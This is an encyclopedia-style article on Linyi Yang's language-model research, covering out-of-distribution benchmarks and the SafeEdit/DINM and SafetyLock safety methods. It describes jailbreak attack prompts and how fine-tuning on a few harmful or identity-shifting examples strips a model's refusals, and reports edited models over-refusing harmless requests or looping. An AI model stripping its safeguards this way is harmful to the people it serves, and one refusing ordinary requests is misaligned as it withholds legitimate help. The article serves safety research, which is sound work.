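# Linyi Yang's research on detoxifying and testing language models

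## Linyi Yang's career and his tests of models on unfamiliar inputs

Linyi Yang (杨林易) is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with text. His AI safety work consists of two co-written papers on language models, the systems behind chatbots. One introduced SafeEdit, a benchmark of harmful questions and attack prompts, and DINM, a method that tries to remove unsafe behavior by changing part of a model. The other introduced SafetyLock, a method for restoring a model's safety after further training has weakened it. By then, Yang had spent several years on an older question in his field, which is how much accuracy a language model loses when its input differs from the text it was trained on. Safety training has the same problem, because a model that refuses every harmful request its developers thought of can still answer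 one they didn't.

Yang's website lists his supervisors as Barry Smyth at University College Dublin, where he did his doctoral work, Yue Zhang at Westlake University in Hangzhou, and Jun Wang at University College London. He is now an assistant professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen. SUSTech's *Faculty* page lists his fields as NLP, machine learning and agents, and its *Recruitment* page gives his department as Statistics and Data Science. (The identification rests on the matching name and fields; his website also lists a SUSTech master's student.) The website describes his interests as AI "co-scientists", reasoning, and open-ended exploration driven by curiosity. It has no statement on AI risk or governance, so his papers are a better guide to his work, though he wrote most of them with others.

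In NLP, the first author has usually done most of the work, so author order is a rough guide to credit. The ACL Anthology, an archive of the field's main conferences, lists Yang eighth of ten on the SafeEdit and DINM paper. He is second of five on SafetyLock. He is first on GLUE-X, a benchmark of unfamiliar test data, with Shuibai Zhang listed as an equal contributor, and first on a 2023 survey of the same subject. A Linyi Yang is also third of five authors on a 2026 paper about jailbreaks and content filters, but this may be a different person with the same name. A preview edition of the Anthology's *Linyi Yang* page files that paper under an unverified entry.

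### Unfamiliar inputs and spurious correlation

A few terms recur throughout this work. A model's *weights* are the stored numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Its *activations* are the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* differs systematically from the data a model was trained on.

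Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, write the OOD condition as P_train ≠ P_test, meaning that the training and test examples come from different probability distributions. Almost any two datasets satisfy this inequality, but they also require the test distribution to be "significantly different" from the training one. They sort the causes of failure into two groups. Under "systematic data variance", the text itself changes, as when a program that picks out names in news stories has to pick out chemicals and symptoms in medical texts. Under "distorted features", the model has learned the wrong cue. In one well-known dataset, for example, models must decide whether one sentence follows from another, but the length of the second sentence partly predicts the answer.

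A classifier trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative can learn the wrong cue. Suppose 100 of its training reviews mention the director Christopher Nolan, and 90 of those are positive. *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical example: "Nolan's films always shock people, thanks to his superb directing skills." The word "superb" makes this review positive, but training rewards only correct labels, and a classifier that treats "Nolan" as praise gets 90 of the 100 right. This is called a spurious correlation, because the name goes along with the label in the data without being the reason for it. Test reviews from the same website follow the same pattern, so the classifier still scores well on them. But when a reviewer calls the latest Nolan film a bore, the name pushes the prediction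 the wrong way. The classifier also loses accuracy on kettle reviews, where the name never appears and it needs the cues it failed to learn because it relied on "Nolan".

An ordinary test set cannot reveal the fault because the training and test reviews share it, so models should be tested on text from other sources. SafeEdit later tested safety in the same way, with harmful questions and jailbreaks that were not used in the edit.

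### GLUE-X

GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, was for some years the standard measure of language understanding in NLP, and by the time of GLUE-X more than 20 single models on its leaderboard had outscored the human baseline. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether models would still score as well on text from other sources. They kept GLUE's training data for eight tasks but replaced the test data with text from other sources that had the same kinds of label. For example, they fine-tuned models on SST-2, a set of snippets from film reviews, then tested them on full reviews from IMDB, business reviews from Yelp and product reviews from Amazon and Flipkart, without training them on text from those sites. For the grammar task, the team built its own test set of 304,277 items from high-school English exams. They labelled a question as acceptable English when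 it was completed with the right answer and unacceptable when it was completed with a wrong one ("Yes, there isn't"). The number of out-of-distribution datasets is given as 15 in the preprint and 13 in the abstract of the 2023 published version.

The benchmark covers 21 models. The team fine-tuned 19 of them, ranging from about 12 million weights to 774 million, and gave GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 only instructions and a few examples. For each fine-tuned model they averaged the scores over the eight tasks and computed a relative drop:

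drop = (average on GLUE − average on GLUE-X) ÷ average on GLUE

ELECTRA-large, the best model on both versions, averaged 89.18 on GLUE and 74.62 on GLUE-X, a relative drop of 16.33%. The smallest GPT-2 model had the largest drop, 22.88%, falling from 79.30 to 61.16. The mean drop across the 19 models was 20.05%.

The same formula, applied to ELECTRA-large one task at a time, gives a much less even picture.

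| Task (GLUE dataset) | Unfamiliar test data | GLUE | GLUE-X | Drop | People on GLUE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | IMDB, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart | 97.25 | 94.67 | 2.7% | 92.36 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | SICK | 88.06 | 81.14 | 7.9% | 80.28 |
| Entailment (RTE) | SciTail, HANS | 88.45 | 78.74 | 11.0% | 86.53 |
| Inference (MNLI) | MNLI-mismatched, SNLI, SICK | 89.29 | 76.94 | 13.8% | 84.13 |
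| Paraphrase (QQP) | MRPC, Twitter | 89.84 | 77.24 | 14.0% | 78.46 |
| Question-answer inference (QNLI) | NewsQA | 93.65 | 80.44 | 14.1% | 81.10 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | QQP, Twitter | 92.60 | 69.96 | 24.4% | 79.31 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | School exams | 74.33 | 37.85 | 49.1% | 58.98 |

Scores on sentiment, the task from the Nolan example, barely fell. Grammar scores collapsed, which greatly increased the average drop. Without grammar, ELECTRA-large's drop would be 12.5%. The grammar score is also a correlation coefficient, while most of the others are plain accuracies, so the average mixes scales. The GLUE scores may also be slightly too high. GLUE keeps the labels of its real test sets private, so the team measured performance on familiar data using GLUE's validation sets, and they had picked each model's best version by its performance on familiar data.

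People also lost accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets. The team hired annotators, showed them instructions and a few examples from the familiar dataset, and had them label 1,000 items from each unfamiliar one. Their average fell from 87.10 to 80.14, a drop of about 8%. Some of the new data must therefore be harder or more sloppily labeled, and only the rest of the models' loss is evidence of a weakness in the models. Human annotators still beat every fine-tuned model on five of the eight tasks, although the human figures for three of those five were provisional, according to a footnote.

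The appendix mistakenly compares GPT-3.5's drop of 11.49, which is a difference in points (78.39 minus 66.90), with the human figure, which is a ratio. By the formula used for the fine-tuned models, GPT-3.5's score dropped 14.7%, less than any of theirs, although its score on the unfamiliar data was well below ELECTRA-large's. Yang and colleagues advise treating the GPT results with caution because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the training data already included the test sets.

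Model size helped less than one might expect. T5-small, with 61 million weights, lost 18.6%, while GPT2-large, with nearly thirteen times as many, lost 20.5%. A model's score on familiar data usually predicted its score on unfamiliar data, but on MRPC the two scores were negatively correlated.

The team removed words from reviews to find which ones a model's prediction depended on, then compared those with the words that human readers had marked as decisive. RoBERTa-large ranked third of 19 models on unfamiliar data overall but last in agreement with the human readers on sentiment, with an overlap score of 11.45 out of 100. ELECTRA-small, a much weaker model, had the highest overlap at 20.54. So a good score on unfamiliar data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the words a person would point to. The measure is not very reliable, however, because RoBERTa-large ranked second in agreement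 on an inference dataset.

### Training data that breaks the shortcut

A classifier may mistake the name "Nolan" for a sign of a positive review because the name nearly always appears with praise. One remedy is to add counterfactuals, which are copies of training examples with just enough words changed to flip their labels, such as "Nolan's movies always bore people, thanks to his poor directorial skills." With both versions in the training set, the name appears once under each label and no longer helps predict the label. Other researchers had already paid crowd workers to write counterfactual reviews, at a cost of more than $10,000 for 2,500 reviews.

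Yang and colleagues automated the job in 2021. Their program deletes words from a review and measures how much each deletion changes the classifier's prediction. Of the words that change it most, the program keeps those that a sentiment dictionary lists as positive (for a positive review) or negative (for a negative one). It then makes one kind of altered copy by removing the most important sentiment word, and another by replacing each of the kept words with one of opposite sentiment, chosen from 100 candidates that a fill-in-the-blank language model proposes. The program discards copies whose similarity to the original is too low.

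Sometimes the label does not flip, which can reveal that the classifier relies on irrelevant words. In the team's example, a review calls a film "pretty bad" and an actress's performance "overacted". Changing both phrases to praise leaves the prediction negative because the classifier has attached weight to the word "her". The program then replaces "her" with "their" and continues replacing words until the prediction changes.

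The generated reviews improved accuracy on film reviews and on text from Amazon, Yelp and Twitter more than the human-written ones did. The benefit shrank as the models got larger, whether people or software had written the counterfactuals, so the method may not help a present-day model much.

A year later, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022) brought people back into the process in *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, but had them mark rationales instead of rewriting reviews. Rationales are phrases of up to three words that justify the label, and marking them took about 184 seconds a review, compared with 300 for a rewrite. Software then replaced 5% of the other words and kept the label the same. In a further step, annotators identified irrelevant words that the trained model was relying on. For example, the model had associated the title "Soylent Green" with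 good reviews, so the software produced copies that praised "Gang Orange" and "Village Spring" instead.

The paper's most striking result is on tweets, where a classifier trained on 50 labeled film reviews plus 350 generated variants got 80.54% right, while the same model trained on all 1,707 labeled reviews got 71.17%. The two were nearly equal on the other sources, with the small mixture scoring 93.03% against 93.66% on Yelp and 90.09% against 90.29% on Amazon. On film reviews like those in the training set, the small mixture did worse, at 90.16% against 93.23%. The variants also contributed less to the tweet result than it seems, because 50 labeled reviews without variants reached 77.28%, about two-thirds of the way from 71.17% to 80.54%, though that figure has a spread of 9 points either way. The safer conclusion is that 50 reviews with marked rationales can nearly match 1,707 without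 them, which is useful when labels are expensive.

Changing the order of training requires even fewer resources. In GLUE-X, the team first trained only a model's final layer and then fine-tuned the whole model. On unfamiliar inference data, this worked slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. In *Learning to Generalize for Cross-domain QA*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined this method with prompting and reported an average improvement of 4.5% to 7.9% on question answering across subject areas.

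### From financial news to chatbots

Yang's interest in counterfactuals began in finance, as a way to explain predictions. In *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification*, Yang, Kenny and colleagues (2020) presented a system that showed users which changes to a news text about mergers and acquisitions would have changed the model's prediction. People in their trials found its explanations markedly more plausible than those from earlier methods. In *Measuring Consistency in Text-based Financial Forecasting Models*, Yang, Ma and Zhang (2023) built FinTrust, which rewords financial text without altering its meaning and checks whether the forecast changes. It often did, and they concluded that text-based methods of the time were unsuitable for robust market prediction.

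Tests of this kind depend on rewording the input without changing its meaning, which takes some care. The survey by Yang and colleagues gives the example "I thank my mother, Anna, Smith and John", which thanks four people. Removing the first comma reduces the number to three, so a model would be right to change its answer.

Yang also worked on three projects concerning the robustness of chatbots and large prompted models. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) tested OpenAI's chatbot on OOD inputs and on adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Yang is seventh of its 13 authors. He is also seventh of 11 authors on *PromptBench*, which tests how well a model copes with adversarial prompts, in which the instructions are altered instead of the input. He is first author on *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-context Learners* (2024), which proposes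 a remedy called SuperContext that supplies a large model, through its prompt, with knowledge gained from labeled examples.

The GLUE-X scores are now out of date. The largest model the team fine-tuned had 774 million weights, and the newest system in the comparison was GPT-3.5. The method is dated too, because it depends on knowing what data a model was trained on. Yang and colleagues noted in the GLUE-X paper that when a developer does not disclose this data, outsiders cannot tell which inputs are out of distribution. Researchers can still change one detail that should or should not affect the answer, and see whether it does.

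Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, applied causal analysis to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Yang is fourth of the five authors. They found that the answer often did not follow from the written reasoning as it should, and that spurious correlations were one consequence. Worked examples in the prompt strengthened the link between reasoning and answer, while fine-tuning and training on human feedback weakened it. A larger model alone did not repair the link, which casts some doubt on the hope, encouraged by the 2021 results, that scale would gradually eliminate shortcuts.

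Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in models that handle both images and text. In *KnowDR-REC*, they gave 18 leading models a picture and a description that requires outside knowledge to understand, and asked them to locate the thing described. They then changed one fact in the description (an entity, a relation or a date) so that it no longer fitted. A model that understood the description should have detected the mismatch. The results showed that high scores often depended on fragile visual shortcuts. The sixth of the seven authors is named Linyi Yang, but the Anthology listing alone does not show whether he is the same person.

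## Editing weights to remove unsafe behavior: SafeEdit and DINM

Knowledge editing means changing a small part of a model's weights to alter one behavior and leave the rest intact. Researchers developed it mainly for correcting facts, such as the name of a country's president. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, applied it to detoxification, which means changing a model so that it stops giving harmful answers, including to jailbreaks. Most editing methods look for the subject of a sentence and change the weights that store facts about it. These methods don't suit jailbreaks, which often have no clear subject, and the harm in an answer lies in its overall meaning. The team therefore built a benchmark, SafeEdit, and a new editing method, Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM), named after the monitoring of patients'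 nerves during surgery.

### What SafeEdit measures

SafeEdit combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts to make jailbreaks. The team collected unsafe answers by giving these jailbreaks to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and safe answers by giving GPT-4 the questions alone. DINM uses both the safe and unsafe answers for each item.

The main score is *defense success*, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers safely after being edited on them. A separate classifier, which the team trained and which is about 97% accurate, judges whether each answer is safe. The team edited the model on one prompt, scored it, and restored the original weights before moving to the next. The published score is therefore an average over 1,350 copies of the model, each edited on a single test item.

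*Defense generalization* is the same share for inputs not used in the edit. SafeEdit measures it on four kinds of input: the harmful question with no attack prompt, the same question with a different attack prompt, a different question with the same attack prompt, and a different question with a different attack prompt. The benchmark also scores fluency, question answering and summarization to show how much an edit harms the model's other abilities.

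### How DINM edits a model

DINM starts from one jailbreak, X, with its safe and unsafe answers. A language model processes text in a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA2-7B-Chat), and each layer passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, to the next. DINM runs the model on X followed by the safe answer, then on X followed by the unsafe answer, and picks the layer where the hidden states differ most:

ℓ* = argmax_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖₂

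Here ℓ is the layer number, and h_ℓ(safe) and h_ℓ(unsafe) are the hidden states at that layer for the texts with the safe and unsafe answers. The double bars with a subscript 2 mean Euclidean distance, and argmax returns the ℓ that makes this distance largest. Wang and colleagues call ℓ* the toxic layer.

Every layer contains a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists mainly of matrices of weights. DINM changes only the one that produces the MLP's output, usually called the second matrix, and only in the toxic layer. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat this matrix holds about 45 million of the model's 6.7 billion weights, or less than 1%. A few training steps adjust it to reduce the following loss:

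loss = c · [−log P_new(Y | X, S)] + KL(P_new(· | N), P_old(· | N))

P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the original and edited models assign to pieces of text. Y is the safe answer, and S is a suffix prompt, a fixed safety instruction that DINM adds after the jailbreak. The first term is zero when the edited model is certain to give the safe answer, and it grows as that answer becomes less likely. N is an ordinary general-knowledge question with its answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the dot stands for every possible next piece of text. The second term therefore penalizes any change in how the model handles N. The constant c weights the first term relative to the second.

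A single ordinary question represents all the other behavior the model should keep, and later tests suggest that this is a weak safeguard.

### Results and ablations

Average defense generalization rose from 43.51% to 86.74% on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and from 47.30% to 96.84% on Mistral-7B. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, give the LLaMA2 figures test by test:

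| Input to LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Safe before edit | Safe after edit |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak used in the edit | 44.44% | 96.02% |
| Harmful question alone | 84.30% | 95.58% |
| Same question, new attack prompt | 22.00% | 77.28% |
| New question, same attack prompt | 46.59% | 96.55% |
| New question, new attack prompt | 21.15% | 77.54% |

The edit carried over almost perfectly to new questions but less well to new attack prompts, where more than a fifth of the answers were still unsafe. This is partly because the new attack prompts were more effective to begin with. But the edit also removed a smaller share of the failures, 71% with a new attack prompt compared with 93% with the original one. The edited model may be reacting partly to the wording of the one attack prompt it was trained on, as a sentiment classifier can react to a director's name.

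After editing, LLaMA2's question-answering score fell from 55.15 to 53.37 and its summarization score from 22.29 to 20.22. Wang and colleagues describe the effect of editing on general abilities as relatively minor.

They also ran ablations, repeating the experiments with one part of the method removed. The choice of layer mattered more than any other component. Editing a random layer instead of the toxic one lowered the average over all five tests from 96.55% to 67.88% on Mistral-7B and from 88.59% to 80.26% on LLaMA2. However, the unedited LLaMA2 averages 43.70% on the same tests, so editing a random layer still achieved about four-fifths of the gain, and most of the improvement on that model cannot depend on finding a special "toxic" location.

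Removing the suffix prompt hurt results less than choosing a random layer. The team also tested the suffix prompt without changing the weights. This produced part of the gain, but it was far less effective than the full method and hurt general performance more. Still, the headline figures compare an unedited model without the prompt to an edited model with it, so they include some safety gain that the prompt can provide without the edit.

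Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit generalizes because different kinds of harmful prompt trigger the same region of the model. On Mistral-7B, DINM selected the final layer for all 1,350 test items. On LLaMA2, it selected layer 29 for 1,147 items, layer 30 for 182 and layer 32 for 21. Mistral's toxic layers were more concentrated and its edits generalized better, which fits the hypothesis, but this compares only two models. Hidden states also tend to be larger in later layers, so the largest absolute difference would often fall near the end anyway.

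Lu and colleagues later chose a different layer to edit from the one DINM edits. They looked for the layer where a simple classifier could best tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which fell between layers 10 and 15 in all three of their models, including LLaMA2-7B-Chat. They edited a copy of the MLP matrix there and got higher detoxification scores on LLaMA2 than DINM did. A late layer may be a convenient place to change an answer even if the harmful behavior originates elsewhere.

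### Does DINM erase toxicity?

Wang and colleagues compared DINM with two standard ways of making models safer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce examples of good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. On a version of SafeEdit adapted for a fair comparison, DINM rivaled or beat DPO, although it used only one example.

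The team then examined the toxic region in versions of Mistral-7B treated with SFT, DPO, or DINM. SFT and DPO hardly changed the measured toxicity of the region's weights, but they shifted the activations flowing into it. DINM did not shift those activations, and it reduced the measured toxicity of the weights by 2.72%. Wang and colleagues infer that SFT and DPO steer information around the toxic region, while DINM makes the region itself less toxic.

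There is no shift because DINM leaves every weight before the edited matrix unchanged, so the same input to the model produces the same values at that matrix. Only the 2.72% reduction is evidence of erasure, and it is very small compared with the rise in safe answers from about half to nearly all. An edit that barely changes one measure of toxicity can still change behavior a great deal, but then the measure doesn't explain the change in behavior. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* itself calls the mechanism hypothetical, and its abstract says that DINM reduces the toxicity of the weights only "to a certain extent".

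Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) omit that caution when they cite the analysis in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They write that it demonstrated that DINM reduces toxicity "to a greater extent" than the other methods. Their own experiments tested a different technique and didn't include DINM.

### Refusals and repetition

The DINM team had disclosed that edited models sometimes repeated themselves and sometimes refused harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal. Defense success doesn't measure either side effect, because it relies on a classifier that looks for harmful content. The classifier will mark nonsense as safe, and it is not given the harmless requests.

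The first large measurement came from the SafetyLock paper, *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which used DINM as a baseline. The team applied DINM to a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave the model 500 ordinary requests. It had answered 99.4% of such requests normally before the edit, but answered only 26.8% normally afterward. Its performance on arithmetic word problems also collapsed. Unfamiliarity with DINM is an unlikely explanation, because two of the five authors, Yang and Ningyu Zhang, had also worked on it. However, the team kept DINM's original setup, which nobody had tuned for this model.

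Lu and colleagues found the same problem in three models. They extended SafeEdit with a measure called defense locality, which compares a model's answers to harmless requests before and after editing and scores how similar they are in meaning. A low score can reflect refusals, repetition or any other large change, so it doesn't show how often the model refuses.

| DINM applied to | Average defense generalization | Defense locality | Fluency, before → after | Question answering, before → after |
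|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 99.40 | 3.92 | 7.89 → 1.20 | 64.83 → 62.98 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 86.74 | 13.55 | 7.66 → 3.43 | 55.15 → 53.37 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.95 | 66.16 | 7.41 → 6.69 | 59.18 → 59.57 |

The better DINM appears to be at stopping unfamiliar jailbreaks, the more of its ordinary behavior the model loses. On LLaMA3, the edit generalized almost perfectly, apparently because the model had stopped giving useful answers to nearly everything. When the researchers asked it to suggest foods for a sick girlfriend, it refused and apologized in a loop. The question-answering score hardly changed on any of the three models, which explains how the original evaluation could find only minor side effects. Short factual questions resemble the ordinary question that DINM's loss protects, while everyday requests for advice or instructions look more like the harmful prompts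 in the edit.

Lu and colleagues' own method, ToxEdit, keeps the original matrix and adds an edited copy. A classifier reads the hidden state of each incoming prompt and sends it through the edited copy only if the prompt looks harmful. With this routing, defense locality stayed between 94 and 99 on all three models. When they removed the classifier and sent every prompt through the edited weights, it fell to 6.71 on LLaMA3. The edited weights were therefore still unselective, and ToxEdit relied on the classifier to determine which prompts to refuse. This makes it closer to a content filter inside the model than to a repair of the model. With a classifier trained on prompts from outside SafeEdit, ToxEdit still blocked nearly all jailbreaks, but locality dropped to about 65.

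### Pseudo-detoxification

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied repetition more closely in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. They use the term pseudo-detoxification for cases where a model's answers count as safe only because the model no longer produces meaningful text, as when it replies to a jailbreak with "Car. Car. Car. Car." They edited six models with 7 or 8 billion weights and counted unsafe answers and severe repetition on 50 SafeEdit prompts.

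DINM removed nearly all the unsafe answers, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B then produced almost nothing except repetition. Of the six models, only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition. Mistral-7B had the higher score in the original paper, 96.84%, but some of that may have been repetition rather than real refusal. Lu and colleagues found only a slight loss of fluency in the Instruct version of Mistral-7B, but they measured it on harmless requests.

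The strength of the edit made a large difference. Dong and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.00001 to 0.001, and the number of steps from 1 to 15. More and larger steps generally led to fewer unsafe answers but more repetition. With smaller steps, Mistral-7B repeated itself less but still gave many unsafe answers. The team therefore proposed counting both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures and choosing the settings that minimize the total. For Mistral-7B, these were two steps at a tenth of the learning rate used in the first test.

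Even with settings chosen this way, edits didn't combine well. A real model would need many edits, but SafeEdit restores the original weights after each one. Dong and colleagues applied ten edits in a row to the same model and tested it on all ten prompts after each. Failures fell steadily only on Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became severely repetitive, while on Ministral-8B the edits interfered with one another and unsafe answers increased. Qwen2-7B improved at first but got worse after more than eight edits. The experiment used one set of ten prompts in one random order, so the exact point at which Qwen2-7B got worse means little. But the results show that success on single edits doesn't guarantee success on several.

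The team also translated prompts from SafeEdit and another benchmark to build mSafeEdit, a set of 100 items in nine languages. On most models DINM worked less well outside English, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and an edit made in English often failed to protect the model in other languages. Qwen2-7B was again the exception. Human annotators judged 88 of its 100 English answers unsafe before editing and 3 afterward. For Chinese answers, the count fell from 90 to 3 after an edit in Chinese and to 2 after an edit in English. DINM can produce a large, real improvement, at least for single edits, but nobody has explained why it works on this model and fails on others of similar size.

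## Restoring safety after fine-tuning: SafetyLock

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can undo the editing or training that made it safe. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's paid service, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a company may make its model less safe without meaning to.

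Small open-weight models still become less safe when fine-tuned. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data from up to five fields, then measured how often they refused harmful requests. Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and field. Math data lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Programming data barely affected Qwen3-4B but cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%.

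Developers can easily miss the loss of safety if they run only general tests. When Seth and colleagues tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but its refusal rate on prompts designed to elicit unfair lending fell from 8.3% to zero. About 96% of its answers to those prompts justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion, up from 67%.

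Researchers have offered several explanations. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, cite evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer, which even harmless training can change. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* looks instead at how closely the fine-tuning data resembles the original safety training data.

### How SafetyLock works

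Zhu and colleagues proposed SafetyLock in October 2024 as a way to restore safety after fine-tuning that takes little compute. It uses activation steering, adding fixed vectors to a model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. The team extracts the vectors from the original model, which still refuses harmful requests, and adds them to any model fine-tuned from it.

The vectors go into attention heads, units that carry information from one part of a text to another. Every layer has them alongside the MLP that DINM edits, and Llama-3-8B has 1,024 in total. The team runs the original model on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe, and records each head's activations. One question, for example, prompts the model to agree that the rapper Jay-Z is an idiot. The safe answer declines to give an opinion, and the unsafe one agrees.

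For each head, the team trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from that head's activations whether an answer is safe. Sixty percent of the data trains the probes and the rest tests them. SafetyLock keeps the heads with the most accurate probes, 24 in Llama-3-8B and 48 in Llama-3-70B, and computes a safety direction θ for each:

θ = (1 / Nr) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (x_safe,i,j − x_unsafe,i,j)

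Here N is the number of answer pairs, r is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) taken from the end of each answer, and x is the head's activation at token j of pair i. So θ is the average difference between safe and unsafe activations. When the fine-tuned model runs, SafetyLock changes the head's activation to

x_new = x + α (σ ⊙ θ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching coordinates. σ is the standard deviation of x ⊙ θ across the samples, and α sets the strength of the push.

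Suppose a head produced two numbers, (1, 0.5) for every safe answer and (0, 1) for every unsafe one. Then θ = (1, −0.5). Multiplying the activations by θ gives (1, −0.25) for safe answers and (0, −0.5) for unsafe ones, so with equal numbers of each, σ = (0.5, 0.125). At α = 2, SafetyLock adds (1, −0.125), which moves an unsafe activation from (0, 1) to (1, 0.875). The first coordinate, where safe and unsafe answers differ more, reaches its safe value, while the second moves only a quarter of the way to its own. At α = 4, the first coordinate would become 2, twice its safe value.

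Pushing too hard also weakens the effect in real models. On both Llama models, harmful answers became rarer as α rose to about 4, then gradually more common again. On Llama-3-8B, steering six heads cut the harmful-answer rate from 70% to around 15%. The rate fell more slowly as the number of heads increased to 24, and was slightly higher at 96. Zhu and colleagues made these comparisons on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so the main results are probably a little better than they would be on fresh prompts.

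The added vector is the same for every prompt, so the team can either add it while the model runs or build it permanently into the bias terms, constants that a layer adds to its output:

Bias_new = Bias + α Σₕ Qₕ(σₕ ⊙ θₕ)

The matrix Qₕ carries head h's output back into the rest of the model. Permanent editing adds no computation at run time, while the other version lets an operator adjust α. Both versions apply the same push toward "safe" answers to harmless and harmful requests, so over-refusal is an obvious risk.

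### Do safety directions survive fine-tuning?

SafetyLock assumes that a direction found in the original model keeps its meaning after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues support this with evidence from one head of Llama-3-8B, the 26th in layer 31, whose probe was the most accurate. In two-dimensional plots of its activations, the arrow from unsafe to safe answers looks much the same before and after each kind of fine-tuning. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned versions stays below 10⁻⁵.

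This is thin evidence for a method that steers 24 or 48 heads. The paper also doesn't explain how it turns a direction into the probability distribution that KL divergence requires, and the angle between the two directions would have been a more natural measure. A mathematical argument in an appendix assumes that fine-tuning leaves the safety-related dimensions mostly unchanged, which is the claim that needs support.

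A fine-tuned model can become harmful while its safety activations hardly change. The probes use prewritten answers, so the model may still distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer even though it has learned to produce the harmful one. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they trained a model on harmful examples while limiting how far its internal representations could move. Between training steps 120 and 480, their distance from the original model's representations stayed at about 35, but the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Similar activations are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, although they may still give SafetyLock a usable direction.

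Other models don't always preserve their directions as well. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared the refusal directions of public fine-tuned models with those of their originals, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Among models derived from Llama-3.2-1B, similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. They measured a single direction in a middle layer, not the directions of SafetyLock's heads, so this doesn't refute SafetyLock's premise, but it does make one head whose direction was preserved a poor basis for generalizing. However, similarity didn't predict how well their own repair would work, since a model with low similarity gained 6.5 points while one near 1 gained only 0.1.

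### Results in the original paper

Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Mistral-Large-2, which has 123 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on explicitly harmful answers, on 10 "identity-shifting" examples that look harmless but weaken refusals, and on 50,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They then gave the models two sets of harmful requests, HEx-PHI and AdvBench. HEx-PHI has 330 prompts in 11 categories. GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmful-answer rate is the share of answers rated 5. AdvBench has 520 prompts and is scored by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The team calculated this rate by searching the answers for set phrases.

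| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful-answer rate, HEx-PHI | Attack success rate, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Explicitly harmful | 70.01% → 3.33% | 49.24% → 0.19% |
| Llama-3-8B | Identity-shifting | 53.33% → 1.21% | 38.46% → 5.19% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary instructions | 54.24% → 0.03% | 42.88% → 0.19% |
| Llama-3-70B | Explicitly harmful | 45.76% → 3.64% | 44.81% → 3.33% |
| Llama-3-70B | Identity-shifting | 15.63% → 5.58% | 9.42% → 1.67% |
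| Llama-3-70B | Ordinary instructions | 30.61% → 5.15% | 20.77% → 1.15% |
| Mistral-Large-2 | Explicitly harmful | 85.45% → 1.52% | 80.77% → 16.92% |
| Mistral-Large-2 | Identity-shifting | 92.12% → 0% | 82.50% → 10.00% |
| Mistral-Large-2 | Ordinary instructions | 49.09% → 5.15% | 19.23% → 1.82% |

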